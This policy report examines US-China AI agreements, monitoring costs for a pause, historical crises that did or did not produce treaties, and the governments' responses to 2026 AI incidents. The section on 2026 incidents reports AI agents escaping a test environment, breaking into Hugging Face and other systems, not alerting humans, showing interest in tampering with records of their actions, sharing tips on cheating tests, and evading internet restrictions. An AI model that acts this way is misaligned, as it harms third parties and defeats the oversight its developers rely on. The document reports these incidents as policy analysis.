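Without an outside enforcer, each government's main remedy for cheating would be to leave the agreement and resume development, which works only if it discovers the cheating early enough to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which both countries stop advancing their AI but keep adding computing power. The follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch the leader if it cheated from the first day. If it started cheating after two years, it would need less than six months because it would have many more chips.

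The less time there is to respond, the better the monitoring has to be, and monitoring costs money. In Gan's main example, deterring a cheat costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that period to about 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. By comparison, Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, calls for a five-year pause.

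Gan assumed values for the costs and benefits, so the dates are only illustrative. The model also leaves out the damage a country suffers when inspectors learn its secrets. Still, the reasoning suggests that a pause should also limit the growth of computing power, so that the response time shrinks more slowly. Inspectors could check this limit more easily than most rules because so few factories make new chips.

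### How long it would take to build

In July 2025 Harack and colleagues estimated that serious effort could make rules on data-centre computing verifiable within a few years. Verification devices outside the chips might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and deploy. New mechanisms built into the chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and then replace enough of the old ones.

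| Agreement | Could states verify it today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

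Baker and colleagues are also hopeful in the long run, but they think states could probably get around both on-chip and off-chip methods until there is much more research.

Progress since then has been small in scale. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, an August 2026 post by a company that builds verification tools, describes a pilot on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips that checks computing work by rerunning it. Another company, Lucid Computing, lets a government-funded team attack its monitoring equipment and publish the results, including failures. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, was still calling for a first set of shared testbeds and a fully verifiable data centre. Scaling from one rack to 100,000 chips in a rival's territory is a much bigger step than building the first rack.

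Harack and colleagues' estimates suggest that a usable system would be ready between about 2029 and 2032 if both governments began serious work in early 2027. Those dates may be optimistic, since the estimates depend on political will. Daley reports that scientists worked for two decades on the design of the monitoring system for the later treaty banning all nuclear tests.

### Agreements that need not wait

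The United States and China could now set up the incident channel, agree on a common list of serious incidents and exchange test methods. They could also each require released models to refuse to help build biological weapons. Americans can download China's open models and test them, as US government researchers did with DeepSeek's. Chinese testers would find it harder to examine closed American models, so Washington might have to give the testers access. Neither side could examine models that the other's companies or army use only internally.

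The two governments could also start with a very high limit on training. At 5 × 10²⁷ operations, ten times the limit in the example, a 145-day run would need a million chips and 1,400 MW. Existing satellites and intelligence services would have a good chance of detecting a project that size. Such a limit would restrain only the largest projects, and better algorithms would gradually make it less useful. But inspectors could practise checking compliance while engineers built the tools needed for a lower limit.

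## What past disasters and near misses did for cooperation between rivals

In the summer of 1963, less than a year after nearly going to war over Cuba, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline and to ban the kinds of nuclear tests they could detect from a distance. This is the best-known reason to hope that a frightening AI incident would bring Washington and Beijing together. But agreements followed only some of the many other disasters and near misses that governments have lived through.

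### What an event can do

John Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely for anything that suddenly draws attention to a problem. *After Disaster*, Birkland's study of the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, defines the term more narrowly. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It harms a particular place or group of people, or reveals possible future harm to them, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland calls these events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will get.

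A disaster can open what Kingdon called a policy window, a short period when people who already have a proposal can attach it to a problem that everyone is discussing. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill, which ended a long deadlock in Congress. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. US school shootings also get enormous attention but seldom change the law, because opposing camps each promote their own explanations. *During Disaster* also cites research in which single events rarely opened a window, while a series of similar events did so more often. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, a conference draft by Birkland (2019), concludes that an event can break a deadlock or speed up a trend but doesn't guarantee any change.

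Most of this research is about domestic politics, where one legislature can act alone. An agreement between rivals requires political conditions in both countries to favor it at the same time.

### Cuba, 1962

Both 1963 agreements were based on older ideas. According to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, the United States proposed rapid communications between heads of government in April 1962. The Soviet Union proposed something similar in July, three months before the missile crisis, but only as part of a general disarmament programme that had little chance of success.

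During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. In December 1962 the United States suggested that governments could adopt, one at a time, measures to improve communication. On 20 June 1963, about eight months after the crisis, the two sides signed the hotline agreement, which did not limit either side's weapons. The United States used the line during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war to prevent misunderstanding of American fleet movements in the Mediterranean.

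In its December proposal, the United States thought it neither necessary nor desirable to list in advance every situation in which leaders might use the hotline. This suggests that the AI incident channel could open before officials have settled every threshold. But using a hotline is voluntary. If the AI channel requires governments to report incidents, officials will need to know which incidents to report.

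The test ban had a longer history, which *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) traces to a Soviet proposal of 1955. In autumn 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began to negotiate and stopped testing. The pause lasted nearly three years, but the talks collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960. In September 1961 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed banning only tests in the atmosphere, which would not require inspections. Moscow refused and insisted on a complete ban. In July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a limited ban because it avoided the problem of inspections.

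The main change between 1961 and 1963, then, was in the Soviet answer to an existing proposal. The missile crisis may explain the change, but Kimball and Boese also mention public anger over fallout, after the nuclear powers had carried out a record 178 tests in one year. The treaty did little to slow the arms race. Kennedy won the support of his military chiefs by promising them an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. Once the fallout had stopped, the public put less pressure on governments to ban testing altogether.

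Historians disagree about how much the Cuban missile crisis contributed to arms control. *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*, published by the American diplomats' association AFSA, says the crisis deeply shook both leaders and gave them the first impetus for real arms control. Bidgood (2025), in *Five Questions on What History Can Teach Us About Today’s Nuclear World*, calls this the conventional wisdom and disputes it. She compared what leaders did after several nuclear crises and found that arms control did not always follow. Where it did, she thinks it was because of what the leader already believed. Kennedy had supported arms control long before October 1962, and the crisis gave him an opportunity to act on it. In an earlier talk, *Do Nuclear Crises Lead to Arms Control?*, Bidgood (2024) argued that a future crisis could even set arms control back, because a president who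 thinks stronger deterrence prevents nuclear war might respond by building more weapons.

Bidgood's explanation fits Kennedy better than Khrushchev, but it was Khrushchev who reversed his position on a partial test ban. He did so more than eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, when he was also quarrelling openly with China, so it is hard to attribute the reversal to the crisis alone. Bidgood also warns against assuming that we know what Trump or Xi believes about nuclear risk, and outsiders probably know even less about what either believes about AI.

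### Collisions at sea

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972 after years of confrontations rather than a single shock. As the Soviet navy expanded in the 1960s, American and Soviet ships and aircraft harassed each other more often. On 10 May 1967, the American destroyer Walker collided with the Soviet destroyer Besslednyi in the Sea of Japan (Streifer and Sabitov, *The 1967 Walker–Besslednyi Collision*, 2020).

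Washington proposed talks in March 1968, but Moscow did not accept until November 1970, according to FAS. Naval staffs then negotiated the agreement in only two sessions of nine days each, according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. The U.S. Naval Institute reports that the first session took place in the same week that the two governments announced President Nixon's visit to Moscow, and that the US secretary of the navy and the Soviet navy's commander signed the agreement during that visit, on 25 May 1972. This was five years after the Walker collision. The incidents gave the two navies something to discuss, but the timing of the talks probably depended on the thaw between their governments.

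The agreement requires ships to avoid collisions, stay out of each other's formations and keep a safe distance when spying. It does not limit the size of either fleet, and the United States insisted on leaving out encounters between submarines. Zhang, a lecturer at Wuhan University who studied the American records, argues that both governments put their other strategic aims first and that the agreement changed the form of their confrontation without easing the tension. Even if he is right about the tension, the agreement could still prevent an accidental war between two navies that remained hostile.

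### Chernobyl, 1986

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. On 21 May the board of the IAEA, the UN's nuclear watchdog, decided to have two treaties drafted, and experts from 62 countries worked on them in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). States adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

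One treaty covers emergency assistance. The other requires a government to warn of an accident that could send dangerous amounts of radioactive material into another country. The notification treaty came into force a month later and now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. Neither treaty restricts how countries build or run reactors.

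The drafters could build on voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had already produced on emergency help and on reporting accidents. The Soviet government also had reason to cooperate, because its silence about the accident had been embarrassing. In late August Soviet experts explained the accident to foreign colleagues in Vienna, and the IAEA's member states formally thanked them.

The Option Space, an online publication on AI and geopolitics, contrasts Chernobyl with the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which led to no treaty. The Three Mile Island accident released little radiation and revealed faults that Americans could correct on their own. It did lead American nuclear companies to set up a body that inspects and compares their plants, and operators worldwide copied this model after Chernobyl. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same maximum severity rating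 as Chernobyl but produced only a nonbinding action plan, probably because the most obviously needed treaties already existed.

The 1986 treaty requiring countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries is the closest historical model for a US-China channel for reporting AI incidents. But the treaty followed the Chernobyl accident, which Swedish instruments had detected within two days, making secrecy pointless. An AI system that escaped control inside a Chinese or American laboratory might leave no trace abroad, so each government would find it easier to stay silent.

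### The ozone hole, 1985

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from harmful ultraviolet light. The chemical industry resisted regulation for a decade. In March 1985 governments signed a framework convention in Vienna that promised cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol, which limited the production of CFCs, followed in September 1987, 28 months after that report.

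The Option Space argues that the ozone hole mattered because nearly everything else needed for a treaty was already in place. The UN Environment Programme had set up a forum for negotiations, and its head, Mostafa Tolba, brokered the compromises. The chemical company DuPont had come to support regulation because it expected to profit from substitutes. George Shultz, the US secretary of state, helped persuade the Reagan administration, which generally disliked regulation, to push for a strong treaty.

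The Montreal Protocol shows that a weak first agreement can become much stronger. It originally required countries to cut the main CFCs by half. Governments later tightened it until they had eliminated 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990. China joined in 1991, the year after governments agreed on a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. This supports the case for offering Beijing something in return for limits on AI. But CFCs gave no country a military advantage, and the substitutes did the same job. No government has a safe substitute that would let it give up the most capable AI models as easily.

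### Hiroshima, 1945

The horror of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki was not enough to bring the United States and the Soviet Union to an agreement on arms control. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have created an international body with a monopoly over almost all atomic energy and the right to make intrusive inspections. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War* (2009) attributes the plan's failure to the Soviet Union's work on its own bomb, which it had no interest in giving up. Nearly a decade passed before the next serious effort at arms control.

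The two governments had held no earlier nuclear arms control talks that could have given them a more modest starting point. The plan also began with the most ambitious measures, inspections and a global monopoly, when only one country had the weapon. The United States would have kept its bombs until the new system was working, while the Soviet Union would have had to stop developing its own before it had any.

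Hiroshima showed everyone that an atomic bomb could kill a city's population, but it also made the bomb more attractive to governments by proving that it worked. Of all the cases here, it is the clearest example of an event that both frightened people and gave a government a reason to race.

### Able Archer, 1983

In November 1983 NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. The Soviet Union put some of its nuclear forces on alert, apparently including aircraft in East Germany and Poland. American commanders chose not to respond with their own alert, and the exercise ended without incident.

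Historians still argue over how dangerous the exercise was. An American intelligence advisory board concluded in 1990 that the Soviets had been genuinely worried. But the relevant Politburo records do not mention the exercise, and several senior Soviet officials later denied that they had prepared to strike first. A middle view is that the leaders in Moscow never expected an attack, but lower-ranking officers might have started a war by mistake.

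Able Archer's effect on cooperation is just as uncertain. Twelve days after the exercise ended, Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on intermediate-range missiles because the first new American missiles had reached West Germany. In July 1984 the two governments agreed to improve the hotline, but Reagan had proposed this in May 1983 and talks had opened that August, months before the exercise.

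Reagan adopted a more conciliatory tone in January 1984, and later wrote that he was surprised to learn that many Soviet leaders really feared an American attack. Able Archer may have contributed to the change in tone, but so may other events of autumn 1983, including the television film "The Day After". Deep cuts in nuclear weapons had to wait for a new Soviet leader. *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat* (von Hippel, 2026) begins its account of those cuts in January 1986, less than a year after Mikhail Gorbachev took office.

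American intelligence at first treated the reports of Soviet fear as propaganda. So even if Moscow was badly frightened, Washington did not know it at the time.

### COVID-19

The pandemic killed millions of people and reached nearly every country, yet DeLeo and colleagues think it fits Birkland's definition badly. Experts had expected something like it, it was not confined to one place, and it spread over months, so people did not all discover the danger at once.

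When COVID-19 emerged, governments already had the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Health Regulations, which they had strengthened in 2005 after the SARS outbreak. They decided to negotiate a new treaty in December 2021 and adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began. The agreement covers preparedness and sharing, but it has no direct means of enforcement, and governments left the terms for sharing dangerous pathogens to a later annex. China supported the agreement, but the United States had stopped negotiating in January 2025, when Trump ordered its withdrawal from the WHO.

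The pandemic mostly increased hostility between Washington and Beijing. Trump blamed China for the virus, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that American soldiers might have brought it to Wuhan. The Option Space attributes part of the difference from Chernobyl to this dispute over the origin, since the 1986 fallout clearly came from a Soviet reactor. But scientists in many countries still shared the virus's genetic data and developed vaccines quickly, so cooperation held up better between specialists than between governments.

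### The record between Washington and Beijing

On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. The two governments already had a presidential hotline and the 1998 agreement on military safety, but American officials struggled to reach senior Chinese officials by phone in the first hours. Officers discussed the collision under the 1998 agreement later that year without settling who was at fault. The two defence ministries got their own hotline only in 2008. They agreed on rules for encounters between their ships in 2014 and extended them to aircraft a year later. By then several other close encounters had occurred, so the 2001 collision was at most a small part of the reason for these measures.

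Some analysts have called for a US-China version of the 1972 American-Soviet naval agreement, as Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* does. But according to an article published by the U.S. Naval Institute, the two countries have already signed understandings with the mechanisms that made the 1972 agreement successful. If so, they need the will to use those understandings more than they need a new agreement.

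The 2015 cyber accord came much faster. In June 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen personnel records, including the results of background checks for security clearances. It later found that the records covered more than 21 million people. American officials suspected China, which denied involvement. The two countries had set up a working group on cybersecurity in 2013, but Beijing suspended it in 2014 after the United States charged five Chinese officers with hacking.

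That September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, the Obama administration signaled that it was preparing sanctions over the theft of trade secrets. Xi sent a senior security official to negotiate, and on 25 September the two presidents promised that neither government would hack to steal intellectual property for its companies. They also set up regular talks and a hotline.

The accord restricted how the two governments could use their hackers but did not limit the hackers' capabilities. It did not cover the earlier theft of personnel records, because that was ordinary espionage, which both countries practise. The security company FireEye later reported fewer intrusions by Chinese groups, but found that the decline had begun in mid-2014, before the accord. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. Pressure before a summit seems to have mattered more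 than any shared fear, so the accord is better evidence for using leverage than for waiting for a disaster or near miss.

In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington said it was a spy balloon, and Beijing said it was a civilian airship that had blown off course. The US secretary of state had already postponed a visit to Beijing. On the day of the shootdown, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers. Beijing declined, saying the American action had not created the right atmosphere. Senior military contacts, some of which China had suspended in August 2022, resumed only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023.

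This is the most worrying case for the AI incident channel. The two militaries had telephone lines, but Beijing chose not to answer. American officials see a crisis line as most useful when relations are bad, which is when Beijing has withheld contact. It would be most likely to do so again in an AI incident that began with an apparent attack.

### Testing five proposed conditions

The Option Space's review of warning shots examines why some events lead to agreement. Its main cases are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19, which its author chose because they are well documented, often come up in debates about AI and had different outcomes. International agreements followed three of the four, if the Pandemic Agreement counts. The review does not estimate how often warning shots lead to agreement, and four hand-picked cases would not be enough to do so.

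It proposes that agreement is more likely when five conditions are in place:

- An established institution has the expertise and standing to bring governments together.
- The cause of the harm is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- Political incentives favour cooperation.
- A workable solution is ready.

The table applies these conditions to the cases above. The entries are judgements, and historians could dispute several of them.

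| Event | What followed | Institution | Clear cause | Harm across borders | Political alignment | Solution ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis | Hotline in 8 months, test ban in 9 | Yes | Yes | Threatened | Yes | Yes |
| Naval incidents | Rules of conduct, after years | No | Disputed | Yes | By 1972 | Partly |
| Chernobyl | Two treaties in 5 months | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
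| Ozone hole | Production limits in 28 months | Yes | Not yet proven | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Hiroshima | No agreement | Barely | Yes | Threatened | No | No |
| Able Archer | No clear effect | Yes | Disputed | Threatened | No | Partly |
| COVID-19 | Treaty without the US after 5 years | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | Partly |
| 2001 collision | Nothing new for years | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | Yes |
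| 2015 data theft | Cyber accord in under 4 months | Suspended | Denied by Beijing | One side only | Yes, under pressure | Partly |
| 2023 balloon | Refused call | Yes | Purpose disputed | Little | No | Yes |

Political alignment separates the successes from the failures better than any other condition. Several of the failures happened even though an institution already existed, while the American and Soviet navies reached agreement without one. Institutions may do more to help governments act quickly once they want to than to make them want to, and they probably matter more when dozens of states have to agree than when two do.

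A clear cause also seems less essential than the review suggests. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, scientists had strong theoretical reasons to blame CFCs but had not yet confirmed that the chemicals caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The results of the decisive expedition came out two weeks later. Uncertainty about the cause of COVID-19 did more damage because the United States and China could each use it to accuse the other.

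Political alignment is easy to identify in hindsight, because we infer that two governments were willing to agree from the fact that they did. The condition is more useful if signs of it appear before the event, as they did in some cases. Kennedy had proposed a partial test ban in 1961, Gorbachev had called for the abolition of nuclear weapons three months before Chernobyl, and Obama and Xi had already scheduled a summit when the data theft became public. By this measure, the frequent meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026 are a mildly good sign. But a summit was also approaching in May 1960, and the loss of the U-2 wrecked it.

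The Option Space acknowledges that its five conditions overlap and calls them a rough map, not a way to make predictions. The review is pessimistic about AI because no international body has both technical expertise and the power to convene governments, and because it may be hard to tell whether a model, its developer or its user caused an incident. The evidence in the table suggests that both problems would slow an agreement between the United States and China but not necessarily prevent one.

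The kind of agreement also matters. The hotline, the Chernobyl conventions and the naval rules improved communication or conduct, while the test ban, the Montreal Protocol and the 2015 cyber accord restricted activities that countries valued. But the test ban left the development of new weapons almost untouched, the Montreal Protocol did not affect the military balance, and the cyber accord covered only hacking for commercial gain. None of these events led military rivals to quickly accept a serious limit on their most important capabilities, which is what limiting frontier AI would require.

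### The near misses nobody remembers

People choose historical examples partly because those events had consequences. Suppose rivals have 100 dangerous incidents and agreements follow five of them. If historians write about all five but only five of the other 95, agreements will appear to follow half of all incidents rather than 5 percent.

The naval record shows roughly how many incidents can be forgotten. A book reviewed in the Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea* lists some 250 hostile encounters between American forces and those of the Soviet Union or its clients. People remember the 1972 agreement. The encounters may have led to it together, so it doesn't follow that each had a one in 250 chance of producing an agreement. But anyone who expected a particular encounter to change policy would nearly always have been wrong.

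Other near misses were kept secret. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. The public did not learn of the incident until after the Cold War, so it could not open a policy window in either country. A near miss that the military keeps secret isn't a focusing event by Birkland's definition, and neither would be one that an AI company keeps secret.

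The count also depends on how much time historians allow between a crisis and an agreement, because if they allow enough, they can find an agreement after almost any crisis. Birkland's studies looked for effects within about two years. By that standard, the Cuban missile crisis, Chernobyl and the 2015 data theft still count as successes, while the ozone hole narrowly misses the cutoff. The 2001 collision clearly misses it, although the two countries eventually agreed on rules for such encounters.

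Counting only signed agreements creates a bias in the other direction, because a crisis can also help without producing a treaty. A frightened government may quietly change its procedures, as the American nuclear industry did more openly after Three Mile Island.

Rivals have also reached agreements without a disaster. The Option Space mentions two, the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States and the Soviet Union both joined before anyone had fought over either place. Biden and Xi made their 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons without an AI accident to prompt them. To know how much a disaster or near miss helps, we would need to compare how often rivals agree after one with how often they agree in ordinary years, and none of the studies here makes that comparison.

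## How Washington and Beijing reacted to the AI incidents of 2026

We can't make that comparison from one year, but we can follow a series of AI incidents in 2026 and the two governments' responses almost day by day. If frightening events create political will, we would expect both governments to have then taken steps that they were not already planning and that related to what went wrong.

### The incidents

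The year's first alarm came in April, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was so good at finding holes in cyber-defences that the company could not release it to the public. Chinese state media were sceptical at first but soon wrote of "unprecedented cyber-attack capabilities", according to The Economist's *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* (2026), published shortly before the Beijing summit. By then the Trump administration, which had preferred to leave AI developers alone, was considering whether to have new models vetted.

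In July OpenAI was testing how well about 1,200 agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents escaped from their test environment, and nearly 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI and independent researchers published their investigations on 26 August. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* summarises their findings that none of the agents alerted a human and at least a fifth took an interest in tampering with records of their actions.

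Other cases came to light around the same time. In May and June, OpenAI agents had taken over a German programmers' website and used it to swap tips on cheating in tests. Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed breaches. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had entered three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, in what became known as the Medicare case.

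| Date | Incident or disclosure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | | Trump and Xi agree in Busan, South Korea, to "work together" on AI |
| April 2026 | Anthropic announces Mythos | |
| May | | The two governments announce the AI dialogue, and China issues guidelines on AI agents |
| June | | Trump's order on testing models before release |
| 11–21 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face (11–13), which discloses the attack (16), and OpenAI admits responsibility (21) | Xi calls for human control of AI in Shanghai (17) |
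| July | Anthropic discloses its breaches (30) | The "Pacing the Frontier" letter |
| August | Investigators publish their reports (26) | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some of their work |
| 1–17 September | The German case becomes widely known | Chinese officials cite the incidents, and Trump rejects guardrails |
| 20 September | | Bessent proposes an alert system |
| 25 September | | Trump and Xi agree to establish an incident channel |
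| November | Outages disrupt American banks and airlines | A new chip rule (16), then talk of human control and "joint guardrails" (19–20) |

### What was already under way

The attack on Hugging Face can't have prompted the AI dialogue, which the two governments had announced two months earlier. On 11 July, before the public knew of any attack, Chow was already writing about the renewed talks. On 22 July, one day after OpenAI admitted responsibility, Reuters reported that the talks would take place in September and described them as a significant outcome of the May summit. The Reuters report, published by AsiaOne as *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026), cites five people familiar with the matter, so the planning had probably begun well before OpenAI's admission.

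Mythos is a better candidate, since it alarmed both governments in the weeks before Trump flew to Beijing. But he and Xi had already agreed to cooperate on AI in Busan the previous October. Mythos may have added urgency to that vague intention, or it may have brought forward talks that would have happened anyway.

The American order of June is easier to connect to Mythos. *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, describes how Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, helped lead the response to Mythos in the spring and then implemented the order. If Mythos did lead to the order, Washington acted because a company had demonstrated a dangerous ability, before anyone had publicly reported an attack by runaway agents. That is some evidence against the view that only a disaster can make a government act, although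 the order is voluntary.

Some of the Chinese evidence also predates July. China's cyberspace regulator had included loss of control in its safety framework since 2024, and its guidelines of May 2026 warned of "operational loss of control" in AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Xi's first known mention of a loss of control specific to AI was in his Shanghai speech on 17 July, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from a Stanford project. He spoke one day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and four days before OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. Leaders' speeches take more than a day to prepare, so the timing is almost certainly a coincidence.

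### What the companies did

The clearest response to the summer's incidents came from the companies that had caused them. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks. According to its own account, *Path to Astra*, it also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had stopped outside tests of its models' cyber abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

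A second OpenAI pause followed another escape. On 20 September, the day Bessent proposed the alert system, an OpenAI agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access, Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training and use of its most capable models with outside tools until it had better safeguards. OpenAI had disclosed the episode by 25 September, so the episode can't have prompted Bessent's proposal and came very late to affect the summit.

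These pauses show that the organisation responsible for an incident can change its behaviour within weeks if it can see the fault and has the power to stop. Neither government had to negotiate with a rival first. But fixing a company's own safeguards is a much smaller step than slowing an industry. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter had raised the idea of an industry slowdown in July, and the title of Amodei's September essay echoed it, but neither government took it up. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said in September that China had "already rejected" a slower pace, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

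### The alert line

July's events are more likely to have influenced the incident channel than any other government response. In May, Bessent talked about keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, but by early September the American agenda had moved to attacks directed by AI. According to a source in The Indian Express' *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks*, one proposal was to ask American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. The report appeared about a week after investigators described how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

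On 20 September Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. His stated reason was that moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). He does not seem to have named any incident as the cause. His reason is consistent with the Hugging Face case having prompted the proposal, but equally consistent with the US wanting to know more about Chinese AI.

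The same source told Reuters that Washington also feared a future Chinese model with Mythos's abilities and wanted to discuss the alleged copying of American models. An alert line would be useful against the danger from such a Chinese model even if no American agent had ever escaped.

Beijing has more directly linked the incidents to a need for disclosure. On 17 September, three days before Bessent's proposal, China's Ministry of State Security published an article about the German website. According to Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website*, the ministry complained that the companies involved had noticed the agents' activity within weeks but had not promptly disclosed the details, and that similar activity had then reappeared on another platform. The ministry did not call for a line to Washington, but its objection to late disclosure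 suggests an obvious reason for Beijing to accept an offer of earlier warnings.

Kyle Chan had suggested a hotline before the Beijing summit and the attack, so American officials did not need a new idea after July. This is roughly what Kingdon would predict. The earlier proposal also makes the attack's effect hard to measure, since officials might have chosen a hotline anyway as an easy first step.

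Some invented figures show what "may have helped" could mean. Suppose the governments had a 40 percent chance of agreeing on a channel by the end of September without the summer's incidents, and a 70 percent chance with them. If the incidents never prevented an agreement that would otherwise have happened, then 30 of every 70 agreements, or about 43 percent, would not have happened without them. Someone who thinks the hotline was nearly certain by May would put the share much lower.

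The channel's limits are another reason to doubt that the July attack directly led to it. Bessent's wording covered national security events, but the July attack was an accident in which one American company's agents broke into another American company. It is unclear whether such an attack would trigger an alert. VOA quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who thought one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. If officials adopt that definition, the connection between the July attack and the channel will look much stronger.

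### Trade and the wish for results

The trade calendar is another possible explanation. When Bessent made his proposal, the tariff truce and China's suspension of its rare-earth export controls were both due to expire on 10 November. The two governments needed to keep relations calm, and the officials negotiating over tariffs also led the AI talks. Xinhua's first account of the September meeting listed AI alongside trade and investment and did not mention the American proposal. Beijing accepted a channel within days, at a summit where the two governments also extended the truce to January.

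A channel was also convenient to announce, because neither side had to give up any chips or models and both presidents could present themselves as responsible. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group made a similar point about Shenzhen in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, suggesting that both sides might want to show results on something relatively easy. He was talking about farm trade, which he contrasted with AI, but a telephone line is also much easier than most things on the AI agenda.

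Trade and the summit calendar explain well why the two governments announced something in late September, but not as well why the announcement concerned AI incidents, since other harmless promises were available. The most plausible explanation is that a summit and a truce gave the governments a reason to announce something, and the summer's incidents made this promise more attractive. A record of what Bessent's team planned to offer in June, before anyone had heard of the Hugging Face attack, would be better evidence.

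### The words of November

Trump spoke more favorably of AI guardrails as the autumn went on. Axios reported that in September he said a "strong and smart" president was the only guardrail AI needed. He later said "I don't mind guardrails", and on 20 November he announced that he and Xi would have joint ones. He told reporters that the problem with super intelligence was that "it may be too super" (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)).

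The July incidents were followed by other disruptions. In the week before the announcement, a global outage affected hundreds of millions of Microsoft users, and a nationwide halt to American air travel disrupted more than 18,000 flights, according to The Times of Israel's *White House cyber director fired after national tech outages* (2026). Cybersecurity experts thought the likely cause was companies rushing to patch software flaws, which AI tools had made much easier to find. The top American intelligence official said the outages were separate and not a coordinated attack. Cairncross, the White House cyber director, was fired on 19 November.

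These outages hurt ordinary Americans far more visibly than the attack on Hugging Face, and they came just after Trump's party had lost both chambers of Congress. KJZZ's report on the guardrails gave both as context, but Trump is not known to have said that the outages changed his mind. Voters who missed a flight may have blamed AI, their airline or the government's response. Yudkowsky and Soares expected warning shots to be ambiguous in this way.

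The rule about human control of military AI fits the year's incidents even less well. None of the cases described here involved an AI weapon attacking anyone by mistake. If the summer's incidents had driven the November talks, one would expect a promise about agents escaping from tests. The rule Bessent announced continued an existing line of diplomacy, since Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

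### How the same events fed the race

Bessent drew a very different lesson from AI-enabled attacks. On 20 November he told CNBC that "any SI-based attack that you see" came from Chinese models, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier (Frudd, 2026). Reuters reported that he did not think competition would affect the understanding on military AI.

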